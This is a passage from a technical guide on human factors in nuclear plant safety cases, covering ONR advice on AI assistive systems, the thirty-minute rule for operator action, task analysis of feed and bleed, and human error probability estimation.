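- Its risk assessment, or another systematic evaluation, shows that it also meets the criteria for each analysed event without human action.
- Its function allocation shows that no function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
- Its response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that do not credibly need manual operation when equipment fails.
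- It needs no important human action for adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

The criterion on human error may be the hardest to meet, because it covers errors of both omission and commission and extends beyond the control room. Dickerson and colleagues note that a valve wrongly left closed after maintenance could impair natural circulation. A plant may therefore need strong protection against Type A errors even if its safety case credits no operator response to a fault. Dickerson and colleagues also doubt that existing allocation methods are adequate for such designs. The main technical basis for the NRC's guidance dates from 1983, and traditional methods do not include passive features in the allocation decision.

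At plants in this category, Part 53 also replaces individually licensed operators with "generally licensed" ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

### Artificial intelligence in the plant

The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI in September 2024. An appendix to ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025) gives inspectors in Great Britain more specific advice. It covers "assistive systems", which take over or support operator tasks such as detecting faults, diagnosing them and planning a response. Some follow fixed rules, while others use AI to respond to situations their designers did not anticipate. ONR generally encourages the use of assistive systems for tasks that people find difficult, such as complex calculations and long periods of monitoring, but acknowledges that the technology is changing too fast for definitive guidance.

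Where an assistive system might affect nuclear safety, ONR wants a person to start or confirm any action it recommends, rather than have the system act by itself if the operator doesn't object within a limited time. Under this advice, an AI system could recommend feed and bleed but could not open the valves itself after a two-minute countdown. This is stricter than much of the research that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed, which includes automation that acts unless someone intervenes in its recommended range.

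The SAPs, by contrast, favour automatic protection over action by the crew. The two positions are compatible if the choice depends on how well a licensee can substantiate the machine's behaviour. Engineers can specify and test a protection system that starts the pumps when certain readings cross a limit, but they will find this harder for a system meant to handle the unexpected.

This seems a better reason for keeping people in charge than any fixed view of what machines can't do. Dickerson and colleagues report that most allocation frameworks reserve decisions for people because machines lack the necessary judgement and expertise. Fitts also listed judgement as a human strength, but machines have since taken over other abilities he listed with it.

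Asking a person to confirm the action raises Bainbridge's objection again, because the operator may be unable to check a recommendation based on more data than anyone could review in time. To address this, ONR advises inspectors to consider whether the system shows the options it rejected, the data it used, and any uncertainty caused by, for example, an offline sensor. Such an explanation helps only if operators have time to examine it and are willing to disagree. Experiments on people supervising AI can test whether these conditions hold.

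ONR also says that a failure of the assistive system should not directly endanger the plant, and that operators should not have to respond quickly to such a failure. It wants evidence that the system reduces workload before the licensee gives operators other duties. Those duties can become their main job, and they may then give the system little attention until it prompts them.

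## The thirty-minute rule

Whether a safety case can credit the crew with starting feed and bleed depends partly on how long the reactor can go without it. The SAPs cover this in two principles about safety systems, the equipment that responds to faults, and in an explanatory paragraph under each. The result, which engineers call the thirty-minute rule, is that a plant should need no operator action for about the first 30 minutes after a fault shows up in the control room.

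### What the principles require

In its Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), the Office for Nuclear Regulation gives the timescale for fast-acting faults as "typically less than 30 minutes". Under Principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically for all such faults, and "no human intervention should then be necessary to deliver the safety function(s)". Under paragraph 404, operators should be unable to "negate a correct safety system action", but able to start safety functions and deal with anything else that might threaten safety.

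Principle ESS.9 applies where people must support a safety system once the need for protection has begun. The licensee should demonstrate that "the timescales over which the safety system will need to operate unaided, before intervention" are sufficient. ESS.9 contains no figure, but paragraph 405 states that, in keeping with accepted international practice for power reactors, "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" from when the safety system begins to start.

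Safety systems must therefore keep working without operator action for the full thirty minutes after they start automatically. Suppose injection pumps start by themselves within seconds but draw on a tank that runs dry after fifteen minutes unless someone connects another. The designer would need a larger tank or an automatic changeover to the second one.

### The timeline

The Office for Nuclear Regulation explains in its guide on early initiation how to test a manual action against the rule. The analyst places seven moments on a timeline:

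- T0: the plant needs a safety system to operate.
- T1: an alarm or display shows the operators this need.
- Tp: the crew has detected the event, diagnosed it and planned a response, and is ready to act.
- T2: the safety case can begin to claim manual action.
- Tc: the crew has finished the action.
- T3: the safety system must have started by this moment to make the plant safe.
- T4: the plant is in a stable, safe state.

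T2 is either 30 minutes after T1 or Tp, whichever is later. The analyst then adds the time the crew takes to carry out the action:

T2 = max(T1 + 30, Tp)

Tc = T2 + time to carry out the action

The action passes if Tc comes before T3. The analyst should cautiously estimate both the plant's and the crew's times. For instance, the time to Tp should include the time operators need to finish what they were doing and make sense of many alarms.

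The table applies this to feed and bleed, using invented numbers. Times are in minutes after the reactor first needs feed and bleed. In every case, the alarm sounds at minute 1 and the crew takes 8 minutes to start the pumps and open the valves.

| Case | Crew ready (Tp) | Credit from (T2) | Action complete (Tc) | Last useful moment (T3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fault | 19 | 31 | 39 | 55 | Passes with 16 minutes to spare |
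| Faster fault | 19 | 31 | 39 | 35 | Fails by 4 minutes |
| Long diagnosis | 41 | 41 | 49 | 55 | Passes with 6 minutes to spare |
| Longer diagnosis | 50 | 50 | 58 | 55 | Fails by 3 minutes |

The faster fault might come from steam generators that hold less water. The crew works as quickly as before, and if 19 and 8 minutes are also the best estimates, it will probably finish at minute 27, 8 minutes early. The action still fails the design basis test, because none of it counts in the safety case before minute 31.

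Better training would not make this claim acceptable, because the calculation would start from minute 31 even if the crew were ready at minute 10 instead of minute 19. The licensee would have to give the steam generators more water, automate the start, or simplify the action until it took less than 4 minutes. The rule therefore encourages designers to change the plant, as ONR intends.

In the last two cases diagnosis takes longer than half an hour, so T2 is later too. Thirty minutes is a minimum, so the claim can still fail even if the crew has far more time than that.

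A long diagnosis also removes a useful safeguard. In the first case, the crew is ready 12 minutes before the safety case can claim the action, and ONR treats this gap as a sign of how much caution the rule adds. When diagnosis takes more than 30 minutes there is no gap, and the result depends much more on how well the analyst estimated the diagnosis. A further 6 minutes of delay would turn the third case into a failure. ONR recommends checking whether foreseeable delays could have such "cliff edge" effects.

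### Why thirty minutes

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) presents the rule as a design principle that should lead designers to provide safety systems large enough that the plant does not rely on quick action by people. ONR acknowledges that the thirty-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Any such analysis would apply to only one event, at a plant with a particular design, way of operating and level of crew support.

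The rule is based on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms before they understand the situation. The risk of error falls as they have more time to reach a considered decision.

American regulators once quantified a similar premise. In *Item B-17*, which assessed whether to automate more operator actions, NRC analysts assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. If these rates were right, waiting would make operators ten times more reliable, but still ten times less reliable than the equipment. The rates were inputs to a rough ranking of safety issues, which the NRC thought could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction.

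None of this explains why the rule uses 30 minutes rather than 20 or 45. The practical argument for a fixed figure is that designers have to size tanks long before there is a control room or a trained crew to observe. They need a cautious starting assumption, which ONR expects licensees to test as the design matures.

### When the clock starts

Paragraph 405 counts the thirty minutes from the start of the safety system's initiation, but ONR's timeline counts from T1, when the operators first have an indication. The two moments are often close together. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021), the standards that western European nuclear regulators have agreed for operating reactors, also uses thirty minutes but counts from the initiating event.

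The starting point matters when a fault develops unnoticed. Suppose a leak begins at minute 0 and no instrument reveals it until minute 20. WENRA's thirty minutes run from the start of the leak and end at minute 30, 10 minutes after the first alarm, while ONR's run from the alarm and end at minute 50. ONR's starting point seems better for judging a crew, since nobody can diagnose a fault without any sign of it. WENRA partly covers the difference in a footnote requiring that control room staff have enough time to understand the situation.

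The IAEA's design requirements call for a "sufficiently long" interval between detection and manual action, without giving a number. Its *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* gives 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant as examples, but analysts should justify and validate the time for each design. *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator ANVS, interprets "sufficiently long" as 30 minutes from the initiating event for all nuclear installations, not only reactors.

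The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts 60 minutes as a possible early assumption for field actions, although the figure is not in the SAPs, and warns that it may be too short even as a best estimate. When the control room directs the work, the analyst should allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis and then add the time for communication, travel and the task itself. For example, suppose the alarm sounds at minute 1 and diagnosis takes 30 minutes. The control room then takes 4 minutes to brief a field operator, who needs another 30 minutes to put on breathing apparatus and reach the valve. The operator arrives at minute 65, which is 4 minutes later than an analyst would expect if they assumed that work could begin 60 minutes after the alarm.

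### The American standard

American designers began with a shorter period, often assuming in the 1970s that a plant should need no operator action in the first ten minutes of an accident. *Safety Related Operator Action*, a review of this practice by Bott and Haas at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that the "ten-minute rule" had no written statement or basis and that designers frequently used other figures.

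The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body that writes industry standards, started work on a formal version in 1973. Its first draft applied the ten-minute rule to all accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, voted against the draft in 1974. It wanted more automation and suggested margins as long as an hour.

The 1976 draft, ANS's *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, covered only "required" actions, those the plant's design depends on. It left out optional actions, which help but which the plant can do without, and unplanned actions in unforeseen situations. According to Bott and Haas, the draft allowed 10 minutes from the alarm for the most frequent class of event and 20 minutes for each of the two rarer and more severe classes. A later draft changed these times to 5, 10 and 20 minutes. It also allowed at least 45 seconds for each separate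 manipulation, such as operating a switch and checking the result.

The drafters knew they lacked the data to justify these values. They set them anyway because designers needed a consistent basis and regulators were settling the question one plant at a time. ANS published the standard as ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984).

The NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation, hoped to use a revised edition to settle the wider question of operator actions, according to the conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The new edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), set minimum times that a design must provide before an analyst can credit an action. ANS warned against using these minimums to set the times in procedures or training. An analyst may credit an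 action at twenty minutes even though the crew should take it immediately.

In 1995, NRC staff proposed endorsing this edition. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's independent advisers, objected that the technical basis was not available for review, according to its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without adopting a time criterion. It relied on improvements made since Three Mile Island, such as better training and emergency procedures that start from the plant's symptoms.

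The current edition is *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which ANS reaffirmed in October 2024. The title no longer includes the word "design", and the scope now includes methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time requirements of manual actions. These changes suggest more interest in whether crews at a working plant can complete actions in the required time.

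In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the NRC warned that more American licensees were replacing automatic actions with manual ones, or changing the times for manual actions, often without properly considering human performance. The NRC judged such changes partly against the 1984 standard, which allowed a manual action only if one error in one manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements. Licensees could use other time estimates if they came from an analysis that accounted for human performance.

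The NRC's examples included Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. After a leak, the crew had to take more than ten manual actions to switch the cooling pumps from a storage tank to recirculated water before the tank ran out. In 1996 the licensee changed the procedure, assuming that 11.3 minutes were available after a small leak. It had tested crews on a simulator that could not model the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically and the crew had extra work. The NRC found that the licensee had not justified the shorter time.

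### Early action

The rule limits what a safety case can claim, but operators may still act sooner. To start or restore a safety system early, they have to know what it is doing. Under principle ESS.13 in the SAPs, the plant should show operators directly whether a safety system is needed, whether it has operated fully and correctly, and whether conditions have exceeded what it can handle. If the system is meant to deliver coolant, for example, designers should measure the flow itself rather than infer it from power reaching the pump.

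The ban on negating a correct safety action applies while a protection signal requires the system to operate. At Three Mile Island, a design that followed the ban would have prevented the crew from throttling the injection while the signal lasted.

Such a block is a problem when the signal is false, because the right response is then to stop the system. Bott and Haas found enough false starts in plant records to analyse how long crews took to reset the injection system. WENRA says the protection system should make it unlikely that operators defeat it, but should not prevent correct actions that a design basis accident requires. A computer cannot always distinguish correct actions from those that would defeat the protection, so part of the answer is to make false signals rare. The SAPs recommend independent channels and majority voting for this purpose.

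### Where the rule does not apply

The rule applies to design basis analysis. In probabilistic and severe accident analysis, analysts use best estimates of time instead. The rule covers only the first part of an event, when operators have to work out what is happening, and the thirty minutes do not restart with each new alarm. If the tank at Salem ran low more than half an hour into an accident, the 11.3 minutes would not break ONR's rule, but the licensee would still have to show that the crew could do the job in that time.

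The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) strongly expects new designs to meet the rule so far as is reasonably practicable. An older plant may rely on operator action within the first thirty minutes if the licensee can show why automation is not reasonably practicable. The analysis has to cover whatever else the crew is doing and leave a margin for uncertainty. Alarms should be unmistakable, actions simple, and training regular. ONR wants the training to emphasise the decision to act, because operators may hesitate over a rare action with serious safety or commercial consequences.

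Licensees of simpler facilities can argue that thirty minutes is unnecessary. At a chemical plant on a nuclear site, for example, workers may protect themselves by making the process safe and leaving. ONR would accept a shorter time for these actions if suitable analysis supported it. It lists seven circumstances that favour a shorter time and gives the example of a crane driver who has to stop when something goes wrong.

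| Circumstance | Crane driver | Feed and bleed crew |
|---|---|---|
| Direct involvement in the task | Is already moving the load | Is monitoring a largely automatic plant |
| Clear signal | Sees the fault or hears an alarm | Has to distinguish losing all feedwater from losing one pump |
| Little decision-making | Always does the same thing, which is to stop | Has to decide to open the reactor circuit |
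| No conflicting demands | Has no other safety task | May still be trying to recover a pump |
| Simple action | Operates one control | Starts pumps and opens valves |
| Information and equipment at hand | Has them in the cab | Has most of them in the control room |
| Clear feedback | Sees the load stop | Watches for changes in flow and temperature |

The exception depends on stopping always being safe. If a stationary load could overheat or was hanging over something fragile, the driver would have to choose between stopping, lowering and moving it away, and the case for crediting a short response time would be much weaker. The licensee still has to substantiate the claim and consider an automatic stop, because a driver who can react in two seconds may be looking the other way.

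### Objections to the figure

One complaint is that 30 minutes is arbitrary. ONR has more or less conceded this, and replies that a rule for sizing equipment doesn't need to predict how people behave. That is reasonable, but it justifies having a fixed figure more than it justifies choosing 30 minutes. A fixed line also treats nearly identical plants differently. In the invented example, the action meets the rule if the last useful moment is minute 40 but not if it is minute 38, though the crew is hardly more likely to fail with two minutes less.

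The American research programme tried to find a better method. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, proposed a computer model that would predict a range of completion times for each scenario, so that a regulator could judge how likely a crew was to finish in time. But the model represented the whole plant as a simple time delay, and it needed a detailed description of the task, which a designer is unlikely to have when choosing the size of a tank.

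Experiments give more support to the complaint that the rule is too strict for simple tasks. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) timed 24 crews from three power companies as they responded to up to ten faults in a boiling water reactor simulator. For each fault, they estimated how long it would take for 95 per cent of crews to make their first correct action. The estimates ranged from 22 seconds to about six and a half minutes.

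Response times did not follow the severity of the event, which the draft American standard used to set its margins. Crews responded fastest to damaged fuel, the only event in the most severe class, for which the draft allowed 20 minutes. They took longer than the 5 minutes allowed for two events in the mildest class. The clarity of the signal and the urgency of the response seemed to matter more than severity. The response to one relief valve failure was slow because an operator had to walk to a back panel and read a temperature recorder.

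These results don't show that designers could safely cut 30 minutes to 7. Beare and colleagues timed the first action, not the whole response, and a simulator is less stressful than a real accident. The limited data on omissions also suggested that crews missed more than 5 per cent of the required actions, so a fast response may still be incomplete. For simple tasks, licensees can use the exceptions.

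The opposite complaint is that thirty minutes is too lax when a fault is hard to diagnose. At Three Mile Island the crew took more than two hours to stop the leak. ONR's timeline accounts for slow diagnosis by moving T2 later, but it cannot easily represent a confident mistake. A crew that settles on the wrong explanation after ten minutes is ready to act, and another twenty minutes may not change its mind. This seems the most serious of the objections, because changing the figure would not resolve it. The licensee has to show separately that the crew would recognise the fault.

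The timeline also simplifies how operators think by treating diagnosis, planning and action as successive stages. Beare and colleagues noted that operators often respond to symptoms before they have a full diagnosis, and use the plant's reaction to work out what is wrong. Operators also memorise some immediate actions. Treating the stages as separate is probably cautious for a credit calculation, since real crews can overlap them. It is less helpful for understanding how errors happen, because an early action based on a partial diagnosis can also make things worse.

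### Passive reactors and longer periods

Some newer reactors allow operators far longer than thirty minutes. Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, claims that its AP1000 can keep the core cool for 72 hours after a design basis accident with no operator action and no mains or diesel power. The cooling relies mainly on gravity and natural circulation. After that, staff have to refill a water tank above the containment building. NuScale claims an unlimited period for its small reactors, which sit in a large pool of water.

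Engineers call this time a grace period. On ONR's timeline, a 72-hour grace period moves the last useful moment for manual action from minute 55 to minute 4,320. A three-hour diagnosis is then acceptable, new shifts can look at the problem afresh, and outside specialists can help. The extra time partly answers the worry about confident mistakes, but only if someone reconsiders the diagnosis.

A grace period is different from the time a site can manage without deliveries. The Dutch draft, for example, asks for enough supplies, such as fuel and lubricating oil, to support safety functions for at least 72 hours, with a target of 7 days. A site could have a week of supplies and still need an operator to act in the first hour.

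A long grace period also depends on the passive system starting, and some passive systems need a valve to open or a signal to begin. ANVS does not require analysts to assume a failure in the most passive systems, but they have to consider failed moving parts in others, and failed signals in the least passive. If the starting signal fails and the crew has to open the valve by hand, the licensee can no longer use the grace period as the time available and has to go back to the ordinary timeline.

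## Identifying and substantiating claims through task analysis

The timeline for feed and bleed depends on estimates of how long the crew needs before it is ready to act and how long it then takes to start the pumps and open the valves. Analysts get both estimates from task analysis, in which they break the job into steps and work out what each step demands of the crew. They also look for possible errors and for ways the crew would notice them. Before this analysis, the licensee has to identify the actions its safety case relies on and define them precisely.

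### Finding and wording a claim

The systematic search that principle EHF.3 calls for can begin with the fault analysis, since every operator action it assumes is a candidate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also expects the licensee to use hazard studies, simulator data and records of past events. Principle EHF.4 extends the search to the controls that keep the plant within its operating rules.

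No single source identifies every relevant task. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020), written for industries with major accident hazards, recommends working down from the accident scenarios and up from the procedures that staff use. Maintenance tasks are easy to miss because many have no written procedure and specialist contractors do some of them. Analysts can also define a task too narrowly. For feed and bleed, listing only "open the relief valves" leaves out the diagnosis, which is probably the hardest part.

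The Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests five questions for specifying an administrative control, and they work for any claimed action. For feed and bleed the answers might be:

- What: inject water and hold the relief valves open, so that the core stays covered.
- Who: the reactor operator, on the supervisor's instruction.
- When: once the level in every steam generator is below a stated value and no feedwater is flowing, finishing before a stated time.
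- Where: in the main control room.
- How: with named pumps and valves and a named procedure, confirming the result from the injection flow and the core temperature.

"The operator will restore cooling" answers hardly any of these, and an inspector could not test it.

The licensee also has to classify the action, as it would a pump. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2026 consultation draft of the SAPs ties the action's class more directly to the safety measure the action supports. In the draft's example scheme, Class 1 measures are a principal means of delivering the most important safety functions, and Class 2 includes measures that contribute significantly to them. Feed and bleed backs up the standby pumps, so it would probably be Class 2, as would the operator's part in it. The action's class, difficulty, novelty and frequency all affect how much analysis it needs.

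### Claims, assumptions and administrative controls

A claim is a statement in the safety case that a person will do something, such as start feed and bleed in time. An assumption is a condition that analysts treat as true before anyone has confirmed it, such as that the operator can reach both valve switches without leaving the panel. If the assumption is wrong, the claim may fail even if nobody on the crew makes an error.

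An administrative control is an action that is itself the safety measure, such as checking on every shift that the feedwater valves are open. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also uses the term for actions that equipment depends on, such as starting the injection pumps that do the cooling. Permits to work and the arrangements for overriding a safety system can be administrative controls too.

A control is different from the limit it protects. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, which the regulator reissued in May 2026, gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet where workers handle plutonium. The limit, or operating rule, is the maximum number of cans allowed inside. The procedure for moving cans in and out is an operating instruction. Counting the cans before adding another would be an administrative control.

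The licensee should keep a record of each assumption until evidence replaces it. Some assumptions must stay true for the life of the plant, and ONR notes that an operating rule can preserve them. For instance, if the PSA assumes that technicians test a valve every month, a rule can stop someone from lengthening the interval without consulting the safety case.

### Working through the task

Most analysts begin with hierarchical task analysis. They write down the goal, divide it into sub-tasks, and divide those again where a failure could matter. The Energy Institute gives the example of "blowdown", in which an operator releases gas from process equipment to lower the pressure. The first three of its four sub-tasks are mainly mental, and the last, activating the system, is mainly physical. Emergency work is harder to set out this way because people go back and forth between steps, but analysts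 can still list the decisions and break each one down.

The analyst then puts times on the steps. *Human Reliability Assessment for 'Flex' Equipment* (Reid, 2018), a paper from the power company EDF Energy, recommends leaving time for the crew to make a plausible mistake and correct it, because a timeline in which everything goes right is too optimistic. Suppose the feed-and-bleed crew opens one relief valve instead of two, takes 5 minutes to notice that the pressure is not falling, and needs 2 more to open the other. In the invented slow fault, the crew finished at minute 39 and had until minute 55, so it would have 9 minutes to spare. In the case with a 41-minute diagnosis, it finished at minute 49. That claim passes the timeline test but depends on a flawless performance, because the same mistake would make the crew a minute late.

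To find errors, analysts go through the steps of a task with prompts such as "too early or too late", "right action on the wrong object" and "check omitted". Using every prompt at every step takes too long, so they usually choose a subset. They also classify each error, because the remedy depends on its type. Training does little for an operator who knows what to do but presses the wrong switch, while a better panel layout might help.

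This part of the work has delayed a reactor design. ONR's *Completeness of the Human Factors Safety Case* records that Westinghouse submitted much of its analysis of error mechanisms, misdiagnosis and violations for the AP1000 near the end of the last step of Generic Design Assessment, the UK review of a reactor design before it is tied to a site. The analysis became one of 51 issues that ONR wanted resolved before any nuclear safety-related construction could begin.

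For each error, the analyst considers the performance shaping factors, which are the conditions that make the error more or less likely, such as workload, lighting and the clarity of a display. These conditions can change during a fault as alarms multiply or instruments fail. The analyst then asks what would reveal the error and whether the crew could still correct it.

The Energy Institute retells an analysis from the design stage of a nuclear power station, whose early safety report identified about 50 safety-critical operator actions. In one of them, operators had to draw feedwater from a town reservoir when the tanks on site ran low. The analysts found three problems:

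| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Operators would have to watch the tank levels for hours while doing other work | Add an alarm when 45 minutes' supply remains |
| Staff might have to find the reservoir valves off site, in the dark or in bad weather | Label the valves prominently and describe their location in the instructions |
| The pipes had no flow meters, so nobody could check independently that the valves had opened | Show the actual valve positions on a control room display |

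The designers could make the changes cheaply because the analysis came early.

If the evidence does not support a claim, the licensee should record the shortfall, state how much it affects the risk, and list recommendations in order of priority. The best recommendation may be to stop relying on people. At one EDF Energy site, a reassessment found that flooding was likely enough to require two independent lines of protection. One line relied on staff to act on a warning, shut down the reactor and prepare the plant. Reid reports that the company judged these arrangements complex and thought they could gradually weaken as people departed from procedures. It used them in the short term and built a flood wall.

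### Feed and bleed, step by step

The table shows what a shortened analysis of feed and bleed might look like for an imaginary plant.

| Step | Cue | Possible error | Consequence | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise that all feedwater is lost | Falling level in every steam generator and no feedwater flow | Crew thinks it has lost only one pump | Crew follows the wrong procedure and loses time | A second person checks flow and level against a separate list |
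| 2. Decide to start | Level reaches the value in the procedure | Supervisor waits for a pump repair | Injection starts too late to keep the core covered | Another operator calls out the level and the time left |
| 3. Start the injection pumps | Supervisor's instruction | Operator starts one pump instead of two | Too little water enters the reactor circuit | Flow meter reads low |
| 4. Open the relief valves and hold them open | Steady injection flow | Operator opens only one valve | Pressure stays too high for enough water to enter | Valve position display, and pressure that does not fall |
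| 5. Confirm cooling and keep it going | Flow, core temperature and water supply | Operator throttles the pumps because the pressuriser looks full | Water level drops and the core overheats | Rising core temperature, and a rule on when the crew may reduce injection |

The crew would probably catch the errors in steps 3 and 4, because an instrument soon shows a result the operator did not intend. Recovery is less certain in the first two steps, because it depends on someone questioning a judgement the crew has already made. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that staff may be unwilling to accept that conditions are bad enough for emergency procedures. A licensee could respond by putting a fixed level in the procedure and assigning someone who is not trying to repair the pumps to watch it. It would then have to show that the shift has a person free to do that.

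### What each source of evidence can miss

The weakest evidence usually comes from a tabletop review, in which analysts go through drawings and procedures with designers and operators. They can do this before the plant exists, but drawings do not show that a valve is stiff or that a gauge is hard to read in poor light. A physical or virtual model of the control room reveals problems of reach and layout, but it may show little about how readings change during a fault.

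A walkthrough on the real plant is better. The operator goes through the task and explains each action, and the analyst can ask questions without interrupting a live job. This can reveal habits that operators no longer notice and would not mention in an interview. However, the operator is calm, has only one problem to deal with, and may follow the procedure more closely than usual.

Drills and simulator exercises add timing, changing conditions and teamwork. They are the strongest evidence for most control room actions. The most complete exercise is a full trial of the finished control room. A simulator can still miss whatever its designers did not model, as happened at Salem, and crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

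Operating records describe real events, but people do not report every error. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore advises caution if a licensee uses records alone to show that an action is reliable. It wants the most realistic evidence that is practicable, especially for actions that are new, complex or important.

Sometimes no realistic evidence is available. EDF Energy cannot rehearse laying hoses in the middle of a severe storm, so its analysts time the task in ordinary conditions and adjust the result, for example doubling it for hoses laid over rubble. Reid reports that the company also does not claim that staff will wade through floodwater, where they might not see a hole or an obstruction, and that it avoids claims that depend on outdoor work in the strongest winds.

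### Work as people do it

If a licensee writes a task analysis from its procedures alone and crews do the job differently, the times and errors in the analysis will not be those of the actual task. For example, a procedure may require a second person to check a valve. If that person routinely signs the sheet without looking, the safety case relies on a means of recovery that does not exist.

The Energy Institute describes a chemical site where workers emptied drums of organic peroxide. They had to fill each drum with nitrogen before putting in a pipe because the vapour could explode. The site had already had one serious explosion. Analysts watching the work saw that the site used both plastic and metal drums, which needed different hose adaptors. Confusion over the adaptors distracted workers from the steps that prevented an explosion. The analysts recommended keeping the adaptors within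 easy reach.

People may not want to tell an analyst that they break a rule. The Energy Institute suggests promising confidentiality and asking how the system makes the job difficult instead of who got it wrong. It also recommends including some less experienced staff, who are less likely to take local habits for granted.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation concludes that an employer's risk assessment must consider people acting outside their training and procedures, because courts have held that the Health and Safety at Work Act covers risks that are not obvious. A new plant has no established practice to observe, so the final analysis has to match the plant and its organisation as they are at commissioning.

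### Arguments for skipping the analysis

Task analysis takes specialists' time, and licensees sometimes argue that they can do without it. The argument often starts with a screening value, a pessimistic error probability that an analyst assigns without studying the task. Suppose the calculated risk meets its target even if the crew fails once in ten attempts. A detailed study would presumably give a lower probability, so it could not change the decision, and the specialists could spend their time on something more important.

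This argument is reasonable, and it fits the call for clarity and proportionality in ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). Its weakness is that it presumes the screening value is pessimistic, which is true only if the crew can do the task at all. If the task takes 40 minutes and the crew has 30, the chance of failure is close to one, and a screening value of one in ten is far too low. The regulator therefore expects licensees to show that an action is feasible even when they claim little reliability for it.

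EDF Energy's approach meets this objection without much extra work. One of its stations has a petrol-driven pump that can feed the boilers if all other power fails, and the safety case allows for failure once in ten demands. Reid argues that such a modest figure is easy to justify once analysts have shown that staff can deploy the equipment. If they cannot show this, they do not calculate a probability.

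The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects more analysis of an action the plant will rarely need, because the task will be unfamiliar, although licensees may cite that rarity as a reason for less. It is also wary of curves that estimate the chance of failure from the time available, which have proved invalid in at least two cases.

The most ambitious version of the argument is that the risk is insensitive to human error. ONR found that the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, met its more demanding risk targets even with every human error probability in the PSA set to one in a hundred. This is good evidence that the design tolerates error, but it does not show that the actions need no analysis. A crew could fail at a difficult diagnosis much more often than one time in a hundred, and the PSA may omit some errors. ONR reported the result alongside a finding that the company had managed its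 human-based safety claims effectively.

Even if the calculation is right, a licensee that relies on its equipment to compensate for human errors may come to accept those errors, or use the numbers to defend a poor control panel. And no one can identify the improvements that ALARP requires without examining the task.

Screening seems more useful for deciding what to analyse first, though analysts still need some judgement to interpret the scores. In an example from the Energy Institute's guidance, a North Sea operator found that starting a compressor scored highly, although the task was largely automated and well understood. The company analysed some rarer tasks in detail despite their lower scores.

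### The operator schedule

A licensee can substantiate a claim and then undermine it years later. For example, engineers might replace control room displays that show the flow in each feedwater line with ones that show which pumps are running. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were running, but the crew did not realize at first that closed valves were blocking the flow. With the new displays, a crew could make the same mistake in the first step of feed and bleed, and the engineers might not know that the safety case depended on the flow reading.

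An operator schedule, which is a register of every administrative control and other mitigating action that the safety case claims, helps to prevent this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation considers it good practice. Each entry can give the action's class, the faults for which the licensee claims it, the equipment it needs, and the document that substantiates it, with a date for review. It can also list the relevant displays, instructions and training, and the people responsible.

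The engineers could search the schedule for the flow display, find the entry for feed and bleed, and ask a human factors specialist whether the evidence still holds. A training manager who wants to drop a refresher course could do the same. This works only if people have to consult the schedule before they approve a change. The schedule also covers only the claims the licensee has recognised, so an unstated reliance on workers leaving a room promptly would not appear until someone found it and wrote it down.

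## Estimating the probability of human error

Task analysis can show that a crew is able to start feed and bleed in time, and where the crew might go wrong. Probabilistic analysis also requires an estimate of how often crews would fail. Analysts express this as a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task. It is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. An HEP of 0.02 means that about 2 in 100 crews facing the same task in the same conditions would fail.

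A human error probability (HEP) means little without the conditions it applies to. "The crew fails at feed and bleed" is too vague to have a probability. An analyst could estimate the chance that the crew has not started the pumps and opened both relief valves by minute 55, after the plant loses all feedwater at full power with every level gauge working. A stuck gauge would change that probability, even though the crew would operate the same switches. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore wants HEPs to come from a task analysis that covers the conditions, although it does not expect numbers in every safety case.

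Plants hardly ever lose all feedwater, so there are too few cases to count how often operators fail at feed and bleed. Analysts have to estimate the probability from something better known. A 2009 report for the UK's Health and Safety Executive found more than fifty methods for doing this, according to NEA's *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015).

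### Tables of small errors

The oldest method still in wide use is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst divides a task into small steps, looks up the chance of each error in a table, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst then combines the steps in a tree diagram, including any chance to notice and correct an error.

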